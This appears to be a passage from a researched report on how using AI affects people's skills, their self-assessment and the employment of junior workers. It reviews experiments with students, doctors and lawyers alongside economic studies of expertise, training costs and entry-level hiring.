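Contractor and Reyes found a gain in a randomized experiment with a chatbot that had no special safeguards. In spring 2025, they gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use ChatGPT, and about 69 percent of them did. The other group had Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without these tools.

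Students who had been allowed AI got 63 percent of the questions right, compared with 56 percent for the others, a difference of 0.25 SD. A week later, everyone took a longer test without AI. The remaining advantage was 0.20 SD in the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 0.27. This later advantage is less certain, since a gap of 0.20 SD would arise by chance somewhat less than one time in ten if AI made no difference.

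Cheating inflated the immediate gain. In the control group, 5 percent of students broke the rules by looking up answers during the test, and the share was 12.6 percentage points higher among students who had used AI to learn. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 0.10 SD of the gain. The remaining 0.15 SD would be a small gain, which an experiment of this size could easily miss or overstate.

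### Doctors who already had the skill

Unlike these studies, a 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested experts at their own job. Its result is evidence against the idea that experience protects people. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the live video. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centers did without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and in the three months after.

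*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided procedures before AI arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterward. That is 6 fewer patients in every hundred, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Unlike the students in the other studies, these doctors already had the skill, so a real decline would count as deskilling.

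The review also explains why something other than AI may have caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign AI, and every center got it, so there was no comparison group of doctors without it. Three-month periods can differ by season, and the patients may have differed too. For instance, once a clinic has AI, its doctors might use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas and examine the others without it. Detection in unaided procedures would then fall even if the doctors were as good at spotting adenomas as before. The range is also probably too narrow. It matches what one gets by treating all 1,443 procedures as independent, although the same 19 doctors performed them and may have changed by different amounts. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the wider evidence, also advises caution about the finding.

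Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial in Norway that followed the same doctors before, during and after using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimeters across.

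| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

With AI, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often, while the experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly. After AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced doctors' rate ended higher, at 36.3 percent, mostly because the doctors with the highest rates did most of the procedures in that phase. If every doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8 percent.

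For experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a drop of about 5 percentage points, slightly smaller than the drop in Poland. The two trials used different measures, and Pedersen and colleagues did not randomly assign AI either. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their results are especially uncertain.

Of the experiments in this section, the Norwegian trial is the most similar to the patent experiment, because it compared more and less experienced members of one profession. With AI, the less experienced gained more, which fits Autor's account of performance. The results without AI do not show the more experienced gaining an advantage, but as in the patent experiment, a difference between the two groups could have gone undetected.

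### The results side by side

| Study | People | Time with AI | Result without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | 487 consultants | Two tasks of up to 90 minutes | No clear difference | Only five questions |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Nearly 1,000 students across all groups | Practice in four sessions | 17% lower exam scores | Exam straight after practice |
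| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Same study | Practice in four sessions | No clear difference | Exam straight after practice |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,058 adults | About 10 minutes | 6 to 17 points fewer correct answers | Immediate test, with no reward for correct answers |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 agents in the whole study | Several months | Faster chats during later outages | Outages not random |
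| Contractor and Reyes | 210 undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | 0.25 SD higher at once, about 0.20 SD after a week | Cheating in the first test |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Up to three months | Detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% | No comparison group |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | About 90 to 180 procedures each, on average | No clear change | Few doctors |

### What might separate gains from losses

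How long people used AI does not account for whether they did better or worse without it. People did worse after ten minutes of use in one study and better after 35 minutes in another, and after three months with AI the support agents had improved while the Polish doctors had declined. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, also found no significant difference by length of use, type of task or version of the model. Within one job, though, longer use may strengthen whatever effect a tool has, since the support agents' gains during AI outages grew over several months.

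The contrast between giving answers and prompting thought has better support, because Bastani and colleagues tested it directly. They randomly assigned the open chatbot and the guided tutor within one school, on the same problems, and the guided group scored about 5 percentage points higher in the exam. But besides holding back answers, the tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the open chatbot lacked. The open chatbot's errors did not seem to cause the loss, so giving hints instead of answers probably mattered more, though the experiment did not separate the two.

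Other studies show the same pattern, but their evidence is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77 percent, while those who had not used the assistant solved 89 percent. Not using the assistant could hardly have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for hints may have differed in similar ways from those who asked for answers.

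Contractor and Reyes likewise found that students who mainly asked ChatGPT for explanations gained 0.32 SD on the first test. Those who mainly had it draft text wrote much better essays that day, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than the control group's. Like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, these students chose how to use the tool.

The support agents' results suggest that complete answers do not always prevent learning. Their assistant supplied replies ready to send, and the agents who used the most of these replies seem to have learned the most. Perhaps an answer teaches something when it shows the reader what to do next time. A student who asks a chatbot how many ways six people can stand in line gets 720, which does not help with an exam question about seven people, but an agent who receives a well-phrased question for a customer can use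 it again tomorrow. Similarly, in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, an explanation of why carbon capture is expensive could contain a fact needed for the test.

The agents also had chances to work alone. Even when the system was running normally, it offered no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats, and agents followed only about 38 percent of the suggestions they got. They kept practicing, and customers quickly let them know when a reply had failed. Tsipursky also thinks this kind of feedback may explain why the agents gained and the mathematics students lost, but notes that nobody has tested the idea by randomly varying feedback.

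Having to check the AI's work was not enough to make people learn. Wiles and colleagues chose tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong on its own, so consultants had to step in several times, yet they knew no more afterward than the control group. The Turkish students' chatbot was wrong about half the time. A careful student would have learned a lot from catching its mistakes, but students have to know enough to notice mistakes and want to look for them.

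Autor's explanation is based on prior knowledge, and the best support for it outside the patent experiment comes from Contractor and Reyes. Among students with low grades, AI raised scores by 0.40 SD on the day but only 0.03 SD a week later. Among students with high grades, the gain was modest at first and then grew. AI seemed to narrow the gap at first and widen it later, but the researchers warn that their experiment was too small to establish differences between groups. Some of the early gain could also have come from cheating, and that part would disappear in a later test anyway.

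Other findings do not support a general rule that knowledge protects people or helps them learn. Bastani and colleagues found little evidence that the effect depended on the kind of student. The doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study had years of experience and still did worse, if the decline was real.

Differences in practice could explain why those doctors did worse while the senior patent lawyers did better than their peers on the redlining test. The doctors' AI took over the task the researchers measured, spotting growths on a screen, but the lawyers kept reviewing drafts themselves.

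### Training practices with some evidence behind them

The best evidence is for guided tutors, mainly as a way to avoid harm. GPT Tutor prevented the loss that came with the open chatbot, but its users did no better in the exam than students with textbooks. Anyone who buys such a tool expecting the large gains in practice scores to carry over to exams is likely to be disappointed.

Well-made AI help can improve beginners' skills, not just prevent a loss. In a study of 274 people reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who had no help. The medical novices studied by He and colleagues also kept some of what they learned with AI. But having no help is a weak comparison, because a trainee at work can usually ask a colleague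 or consult a manual.

Giving students problems of suitable difficulty also seems to help. For *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei and analyzed results from 770 students. All of them had a chatbot instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. For half the students, software also chose each problem from four levels of difficulty, while the other half worked through a fixed series from easy to hard. The software estimated what students knew from their questions to the chatbot and their changes to the code, so someone who kept asking for the answer would count as less advanced than someone who asked what a line of code did.

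Students who got the tailored problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without AI. The experiment is one of the longest on AI and learning, and the exam came at the end of the course instead of minutes after practice. But both groups had the AI tutor, so the gain shows the benefit of choosing the right problems, not whether students learned more with the tutor than they would have without AI.

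Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite a 2023 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which students learned more mathematics when they tried problems before seeing a language model's response. This fits older research on producing answers instead of reading them. The studies of students do not show how well attempting the work first helps a junior lawyer who cannot tell whether their own version or the AI's is better.

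There is good evidence that regular tests without AI show what people can do. In the Turkish school, students with the open chatbot scored higher in practice than students with the textbook, but lower on the exam. Tests may also help people learn, as Roediger and Karpicke found for students recalling a passage. None of the studies described here randomly assigned AI users to regular unaided tests, so it remains unknown whether such tests would stop a skill from fading in daily work. The tests also need to cover the skill at risk, such as drafting for a lawyer who drafts with AI every day.

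### Advice that researchers have yet to test

Much other advice is plausible but hasn't been tested by measuring how people perform without AI. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT report, recommends that organizations customize the screens through which workers use AI. According to the report, a well-designed screen can keep workers attentive and learning instead of losing their skills. The report's design principles aim to help users understand what is happening and to keep their mental workload manageable. Both goals are sensible, and GPT Tutor shows that a tool's design can matter, but a screen that keeps workers attentive may or may not make them more skilled a year later.

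*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested training people to treat AI as a "thought partner" with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Among the best documents, those by people with this training scored higher than those by people with ordinary software training. However, everyone could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant while writing, so the scores don't measure skill without AI. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, which could have affected the results.

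The same researchers had some pairs of employees follow a fixed procedure, discussing a plan aloud and then having Copilot draft it from the transcript. These pairs wrote worse documents on average than pairs who worked as they liked, and fewer of them produced a document at all, partly because many had trouble connecting. A procedure that sounds thoughtful can make work worse, which is a reason to test such advice on a small scale before requiring it.

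Experienced people could try to protect their skills by doing some work without AI every week. Pilots already practice flying by hand, and the Polish result makes similar practice worth considering for doctors. But the Polish doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI caused the decline, that amount of unaided work did not prevent it, and nobody yet knows how much would.

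## The illusion of competence

Workers will practice without AI, or ask for more training, only if they notice that they need it. Autor implied that many will not notice when he warned young professionals about the illusion of competence. A junior lawyer who learned nothing from InFlow but realizes this does not have that illusion.

### Why good work becomes weak evidence

A good draft is normally evidence that its author can draft well, but AI weakens that evidence. If half the juniors at a firm are skilled at drafting, and AI helps everyone but helps the unskilled half more, the two groups' drafts become closer in quality.

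| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of skilled juniors' drafts that are good | 80% | 95% |
| Share of unskilled juniors' drafts that are good | 20% | 85% |
| Chance that the author of a good draft is skilled | 80% | 53% |
| Chance that the author of a poor draft is skilled | 20% | 25% |

One good draft raises the chance that a junior is skilled from 50 to 80 percent without AI, but only to 53 percent with it. A poor draft is still good evidence that the junior lacks skill, but with AI only one draft in ten is poor. Anyone who judges good drafts as if they were written without AI, including the junior who wrote them, will be too confident in the junior's skill.

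Juniors, unlike their supervisors, saw how much of the draft came from InFlow, so they could discount their success accordingly. This is hard partly because the contributions blend. A junior types a rough claim, InFlow rewrites it, the junior changes two words and asks for another version, and after an hour the result can't clearly be credited to either.

The other is that the work feels easy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how, especially for novices, instant and fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check themselves. A junior who spends twenty minutes failing to describe how the mug's ring meets its lid learns that they can't yet do it. If InFlow supplies the sentence in two seconds, the junior doesn't find out. A scoping review maps the published research on a subject but does not estimate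 how large or common an effect is.

### Ease mistaken for knowledge

Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork used the phrase "illusions of competence" in the title of a 2005 paper on how people judge their own learning. Their participants studied pairs of words and predicted whether they would later recall the second word when they saw only the first. They were often overconfident, because they made the prediction with the answer in front of them. Two words can seem obviously connected when both are visible, even if the first rarely brings the second to mind.

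A junior lawyer reading AI text is in a similar position. Once "seated beneath the rim" is on the screen, it looks like the phrase anyone would choose. The lawyer may sincerely think "I would have written that", and has no easy way to find out whether that is true.

The paper *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) connects this research to Elizabeth and Robert Bjork's distinction between retrieval strength and storage strength. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, and storage strength is how thoroughly a person has learned it. People can feel only retrieval strength, so they mistake it for storage strength and choose comfortable study methods that don't work well.

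In the second experiment of their 2006 paper, Roediger and Karpicke had some students read a passage four times, while others read it once and then practiced recalling it three times. The students who only read were more confident that they would remember the passage a week later, but they recalled about 40 percent of it, compared with about 61 percent for the others.

A better-known finding deserves more caution. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who scored in the bottom quarter on a test put themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* takes this to mean that the least capable students are the most confident, but they could make the largest error without being any more confident than the rest. The bottom quarter averages about the 12th percentile by definition, so if everyone guessed the 62nd percentile,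 the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by 50 points and the top quarter, at about the 88th percentile, would underrate themselves by 26.

The closest forerunner of Autor's warning is a set of experiments with internet search. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked people questions such as how a zipper works. Some looked up the explanations online and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated fields, such as the weather, and the searchers rated themselves higher. Their searches had not covered those fields, so their extra confidence did not come from anything they had learned.

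The three psychologists then tried to rule out other explanations. The difference remained when both groups read the same material, and when they were asked explicitly about what they knew without outside help. It appeared even when the search engine returned nothing useful, so finding answers was not what made people feel knowledgeable. Fisher and his co-authors concluded that people who search lose track of which knowledge is their own and which is on the internet.

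Adrian Ward found something similar in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021). People who answered general knowledge questions with Google wrongly predicted that they would do better on a later test without it. When Ward delayed the search results, the overconfidence shrank, presumably because the wait gave people time to notice that they didn't know the answer. If speed and smoothness create the illusion, a chatbot that replies at once in finished sentences could create a stronger one than a page of links, though neither set of experiments tested that.

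### How accurately people judge themselves after using AI

Daniela Fernandes and colleagues tested how accurately people judge their own performance when they use a chatbot in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026). In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than an earlier group who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. For example, someone who would have solved 10 problems alone might solve 13 with ChatGPT and believe they had solved 17. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

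Weak and strong participants overestimated their scores by similar amounts, so Kruger and Dunning's pattern disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also treats that pattern as a poor guide to AI, and calls the separation of performance from self-assessment "metacognitive decoupling". In Fernandes's first study, the participants who knew most about AI were more confident and less accurate. A firm therefore can't assume that a course on how AI works will correct overconfidence, or that only its weakest workers are overconfident.

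These participants misjudged how well they had done *with* ChatGPT. In Autor's illusion, people instead misjudge what they could do alone. Someone can make either mistake without the other. A junior worker might correctly rate an AI-assisted draft as excellent but wrongly conclude "I'm good at this".

The Turkish school experiment comes closer to Autor's meaning, because Bastani and colleagues also asked students how they thought they had done in an exam taken without AI. Students who had practiced with the open chatbot scored lower than the control group but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had practiced with the guided tutor thought they had done better than the control group, though they had not. The second result is a problem for firms that see guided tools as the answer, since even a tool that avoids harm can leave its users overestimating what they have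 learned.

Experienced people misjudge AI's effects too. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks in early 2025, allowing AI on a random half (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had saved them 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they knew their projects well and had just done the work.

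People can also fail to notice that AI has changed their minds. *When the light is on but nobody is home* (Angner, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which experts made decisions in their own field with AI suggestions that, unknown to them, were random. On their own, the experts would have agreed with the suggestions about half the time, but they followed them nine times out of ten, so the AI must have changed roughly four in ten decisions. About eight in ten experts justified their choices by repeating the AI's arguments, often word for word, yet only one or two in ten said it had influenced them.

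Some of the experts may have known they were following advice and been reluctant to admit it. Deferring to AI is also usually sensible, and was a mistake here because the suggestions were random. Even so, people who adopt an argument and then remember it as their own would naturally overrate their judgment. These people were experts, as in the METR study, so there is little reason to limit Autor's warning to the young.

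Overconfidence can also lead people to rely on AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment with 249 people, Gaole He (2023) found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to do this, which made their joint results with the AI worse. A junior who overrates their own drafting might reject InFlow's good suggestions along with the bad ones. The illusion could therefore lower the quality of work done with AI as well as hide a lack of skill.

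AI may make other people less confident. Angner summarizes a large review, published by Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November 2026, which warns that AI in the classroom could erode students' motivation and confidence. A student who hands everything to a chatbot and concludes "I can't do this without it" might be underestimating what they could do with an hour's effort.

### What the patent experiment measured

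The test scores cannot show whether the junior patent lawyers had the illusion, because the lawyers did not rate their own work in any of the graded tasks. The scores do show that the conditions for an illusion were present, since juniors with InFlow wrote better drafts but did no better on average at redlining. They may have believed that they had become better lawyers, or they may have known that the improvement came from InFlow.

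Autor planned to survey the lawyers, and he listed their own perception of gains or losses in quality and time among the main outcomes. But the first results in Google Research's summary concern graded work, and Nordqvist likewise reports no comparison between what lawyers believed and how they scored. Autor's warning therefore goes beyond the experiment's reported findings, though it is a reasonable inference from other research, mostly on students and online volunteers.

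Survey answers could also be misread. A junior who says "my drafts have improved" is right, because the drafts did improve with InFlow. One who claims to be more proficient may be counting skill at using InFlow, which is real and useful at work. To detect an illusion, the researchers would need to ask lawyers right after the redlining test what score they expected, then compare their answers with the graders' scores.

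They would then have to compare juniors with and without AI, because people often overrate themselves even without AI. If juniors without AI overrated their redlining by 0.5 points on the five-point scale and those with AI by 0.8 points, AI would account for only 0.3 points of the error. The survey included so few juniors that it could have detected a very large illusion among them but not a moderate one.

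### How employers misread ability

Supervisors and recruiters face the same problem as the junior in the table, usually with less information, since they see the draft but not how it came about. MIT Sloan's *The Collision*, an article on a book by MIT professor Eric So, reports his view that people are tempted to give up their own thinking because this often looks like productivity. It looks that way to managers too. Nordqvist points out that a manager can easily track completed assignments, turnaround times and corrections, all of which can improve while the employee learns nothing.

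Angner repeats a case from the *Financial Times*. In spring 2026, a New York financier was choosing interns from the first group of students to have AI tools throughout their studies. They looked "wildly impressive" on paper but were "alarmingly shallow" in person. The financier began passing over science and engineering students and looking for humanities graduates instead.

This is the impression of one unnamed financier, with no count of applicants and no comparison with earlier years, when some interns presumably also disappointed in person. The remedy is also doubtful, because a chatbot can write a history essay as easily as it can solve a programming exercise, so a candidate's subject is little guide to whether that candidate did the work. But the financier did find, by talking to the applicants, that they were weaker in person than on paper.

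Better evidence comes from *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert of cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online market for freelance work. Before AI writing tools spread, a letter tailored to the job was a sign of effort and ability, and employers valued it. Once anyone could produce one in seconds, it lost most of that value. Using a model of the market, the two economists estimate that when employers can no longer learn from the letters, workers in the top fifth for ability are hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

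These percentages come from a simulation, but the table of good and poor drafts supports the same conclusion. An employer who understands what AI does will lower the estimated chance that someone who writes a good draft is skilled from 80 percent to 53 percent. The new estimate is correct on average, but skilled juniors now get much less credit for the same quality of work. Strong young workers therefore have their own reason to want a way to show what they can do without AI.

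Help with writing does not always mislead employers. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, Emma Wiles and two colleagues gave software that corrected the language of résumés to a randomly chosen half (*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, 2023). Employers hired these jobseekers 8 percent more often than the others and were no less satisfied with them afterward. For those jobs, tidy writing apparently had little to do with ability, and clearer résumés may have helped employers see what people could do. Employers are more likely to be misled when the polished document is a sample of the job, such as a patent draft.

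A supervisor who works with a junior every day also has more evidence to judge by than a recruiter with a cover letter. Asking why a claim reads "attached" and not "permanently attached" takes a minute, and the answer is hard to fake on the spot. Nordqvist suggests having employees explain the reasoning behind a draft, and the reply to Autor in Issues recommends oral defenses and structured reviews of decisions. Like tests without AI, these methods assess more than the finished work, but they favor people who speak well, and a junior could prepare by memorizing the AI's reasons. The experts in Anthropic's study could fluently recite such reasons for random suggestions.

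### Young people's own suspicions

Many young adults already suspect that AI does some harm to thinking. In a survey of nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28, 79 percent believed that AI makes people lazier, and 62 percent were concerned that it makes people less smart. Researchers at the Wharton business school led the survey, with the polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. It ended in October 2025, a year before Autor's remark. Rogelberg reports the results in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, a *Fortune* article from November 2026.

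The headline refers to "colleagues", but by Rogelberg's account the respondents gave their views about "people", which could mean classmates, strangers on the internet, colleagues or the respondents themselves. The sample also covered young adults in general, including students and people who rarely use AI at work, so it can't show what young lawyers or accountants think. Laziness also doesn't imply a lack of skill.

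People can believe that AI weakens thinking and still believe that they are exceptions. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison gave the name "third-person effect" to a similar pattern, the tendency to think that the media influence others more than oneself. A junior could agree with both statements in the survey, think of a colleague who pastes in whatever the chatbot produces, and feel reassured by the comparison.

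Other answers are more personal. Rogelberg cites Pew Research Center figures, published in June 2026, in which 37 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to affect them negatively over the next 20 years, the most of any age group. But they could have been thinking of their job prospects. Rogelberg also mentions a 2025 study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that linked heavy reliance on AI to less critical thinking among more than 300 knowledge workers. The workers reported their own thinking, so at least some had noticed the change.

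Young workers who notice that they think less when they use AI may still not know how well they would do without it. Suppose two juniors both worry about AI, and both would score 2.5 out of 5 on a redlining test without it. One expects a 4 because she is worried about other people, and the other expects a 1 because his worry has made him lose confidence. Both would give the same answer on a survey about AI and laziness. To find out whether young workers judge themselves accurately, researchers would have to ask them to predict their scores and then test them.

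## What this means for early careers

A young lawyer may know exactly what they can do without AI and still not know what that skill will be worth. Autor and Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, argue that a skill commands high pay only if few people have it and it serves a goal people will pay for. In their lecture slides, *Expertise* (2026), they compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both keep people safe around moving vehicles, but the median guard earns $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380. Almost any adult can do the guard's job, but very few can do the controller's.

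### The simple and the expert parts of a job

Autor and Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. If software takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people can do it, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall. Pay tends to fall and employment to rise if software takes over the hardest tasks, because more people then qualify for the job.

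Taxi drivers are one of their cases. In 2000, a driver in a large city had to know the streets, which took years to learn, and be able to drive, which most adults can do. Satellite navigation then made it unnecessary to know the streets, so anyone who could drive could do most of the job. US employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew about two and a half times between 2000 and 2018, from 40 percent to 249 percent above its 1980 level. Over the same years, their hourly pay rose from 12 to 16 percent above its 1980 level, while pay in other occupations rose from 13 to 20 percent above. Ride-hailing apps also brought in customers and got around limits on taxi licenses, so navigation probably explains only part of the change.

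Proofreaders had the opposite experience. Spelling checkers can find a misspelled word but are much worse at spotting an ambiguous sentence, so the simple part of the job shrank. By 2018, 60 percent fewer people worked as proofreaders than in 1980, but their hourly pay was 44 percent higher.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes a similar contrast between two kinds of clerk. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, whose wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, tracking stock and calculating prices, and were left mainly with counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13 percent and their employment rose 175 percent.

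Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and found that wages rose by 18 percent where the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation. They measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in a job's task descriptions are. The measure is rough, since "sing a cappella" scores far higher than monitoring the arrival, refueling and departure of aircraft. The data end before generative AI, so they support the general theory but can't show how it applies to AI.

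The same task can be simple for one worker and expert for another. AI takes over routine code for senior software engineers and leaves them more time for design, but writing working code was the main thing junior engineers had to offer. Similarly, drafting dependent claims may be routine for a senior patent lawyer but the most valuable work a junior can do.

The same tool could therefore raise seniors' pay and lower juniors' even if nobody's skill changed. Autor's term "skill-disequalizer" refers to what people can do alone, and his theory with Thompson covers what employers will pay for those skills. If he is right about both, juniors' skills fall behind seniors' and also lose some of their market value.

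The theory depends on how much more of a service customers buy when it gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that customers buy a lot more. If the cost of drafting halves and inventors file three times as many patents, there is plenty of work for lawyers. But if inventors file the same number as before, firms may need fewer lawyers at every level.

### Autor's worry about lost specialties

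Autor told *Fortune* that he worries less about mass job loss than about the danger that AI "eliminates some areas of specialty while creating new ones simultaneously". People who lose the old careers generally can't take up the new ones. For example, a 50-year-old translator of technical manuals might lose most of her work in the same year that companies start hiring people to test AI systems for hospitals. The number of jobs would be the same, but she would not be qualified for the new ones.

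Autor and Thompson note that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. New work raises pay because it requires skills that few people have yet. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* describes a related argument by Autor and fellow MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Of the five types of technology they distinguish, they consider only the type that creates new tasks to be clearly good for workers.

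Young people should be better placed than the translator because they have invested less in a specialty. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models the US labor market using LinkedIn résumé data. In the model, young workers respond to automation by choosing different first jobs, which reduces its effect on relative wages. This helps people still choosing a career more than those who have just spent three years in law school.

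Autor said on the podcast *Possible* that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". He and his co-authors found that in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, wages and labor-force participation stayed low for at least a decade. Some economists have compared AI to that shock, including Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

His reason is that Chinese imports only competed with American firms, whereas AI makes firms more productive. A furniture factory in North Carolina lost customers to cheaper Chinese furniture. A law firm that uses AI can draft patents faster and use the savings to lower its fees, take on more clients or pay its staff more.

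This is a good reason to expect less harm to firms, but a firm can become more productive while employing fewer people. Autor's worry about specialties also resembles the China shock in that the people who lose their jobs have trouble moving to the new ones.

### Who pays for a junior's training

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that firms have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take to a competitor. Workers therefore pay for such training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. Junior lawyers also help cover the cost of their training by doing routine work the firm can bill to clients.

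The table shows what a junior might bring in and cost the firm in a year if AI halves what clients will pay for this work.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for the junior's routine work | $260,000 | $130,000 |
| Salary and office costs | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Senior lawyers' time spent teaching and correcting | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Firm's profit or loss | $10,000 profit | $120,000 loss |

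Before AI, the firm could train juniors at no cost to itself. With AI, it loses $360,000 on each junior over three years. It could recover the money later if the trained lawyer stayed and earned less than they brought in. But a competitor that had spent nothing on training could offer that lawyer a higher salary.

Each firm would therefore rather hire people another firm has trained. Autor and Thompson point out that not every firm can do this, because someone has to train those workers. They mention other ways to train beginners, such as apprenticeships, medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators. If AI removes the junior jobs in many careers, they expect these and new forms of training to replace them.

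New training programs are plausible in the long run, but someone has to pay for them. Public money covers much of the cost of medical residencies in the US, and no comparable fund exists for patent lawyers. If trainees have to pay, or work for nothing, people without savings will find it harder to enter the profession. New programs also can't quickly make up for missed years. If firms hire half as many juniors in 2026, about half as many lawyers will reach seven years in practice in 2033.

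The same concern appears in the reply to Autor in Issues. Autor argues that high-level judgment will remain essential even if AI devalues routine knowledge work. According to the reply, this is true, but losing the early training could eventually leave fewer people with that judgment. In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can also lead firms to automate jobs higher up the same career ladder. This is probably because people with the right early experience become scarcer and more expensive, so firms gain more by replacing them.

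AI could also make training cheaper. If a junior could ask it why a claim says "attached" and not "permanently attached", a senior might spend half as much time teaching. That would reduce the $120,000 loss in the table by only $25,000. AI would help more if it shortened training, but the juniors who used InFlow were no better on average at redlining than those who didn't use it.

### Employment of young workers

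The best-known evidence on young people's jobs comes from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the US. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's records to compare employment across occupations that are more or less exposed to AI, based on how many of their tasks it could help with or take over. Software developers and customer-service representatives are highly exposed, while nursing aides are not. In the November 2025 version, they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell 16 percent in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed. This figure adjusts for changes that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations stayed stable.

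In an August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and reported a 19 percent shortfall. That figure is not comparable with the earlier one, because it comes from a simpler measure that does not adjust for firms. By the simpler measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

The 19 percent shortfall compares young workers' employment in more exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones, and is not the share of jobs that disappeared. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the first would now have 89 and the second 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Overall, employment in this age group fell by only about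 2 percent.

Employers reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young people left or lost jobs fell in both the most and the least AI-exposed occupations, and at least as much in the most exposed. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where workers use AI to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising where workers mainly use AI to support their own work.

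#### Other explanations

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared, and may have led firms to hire less. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argued that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

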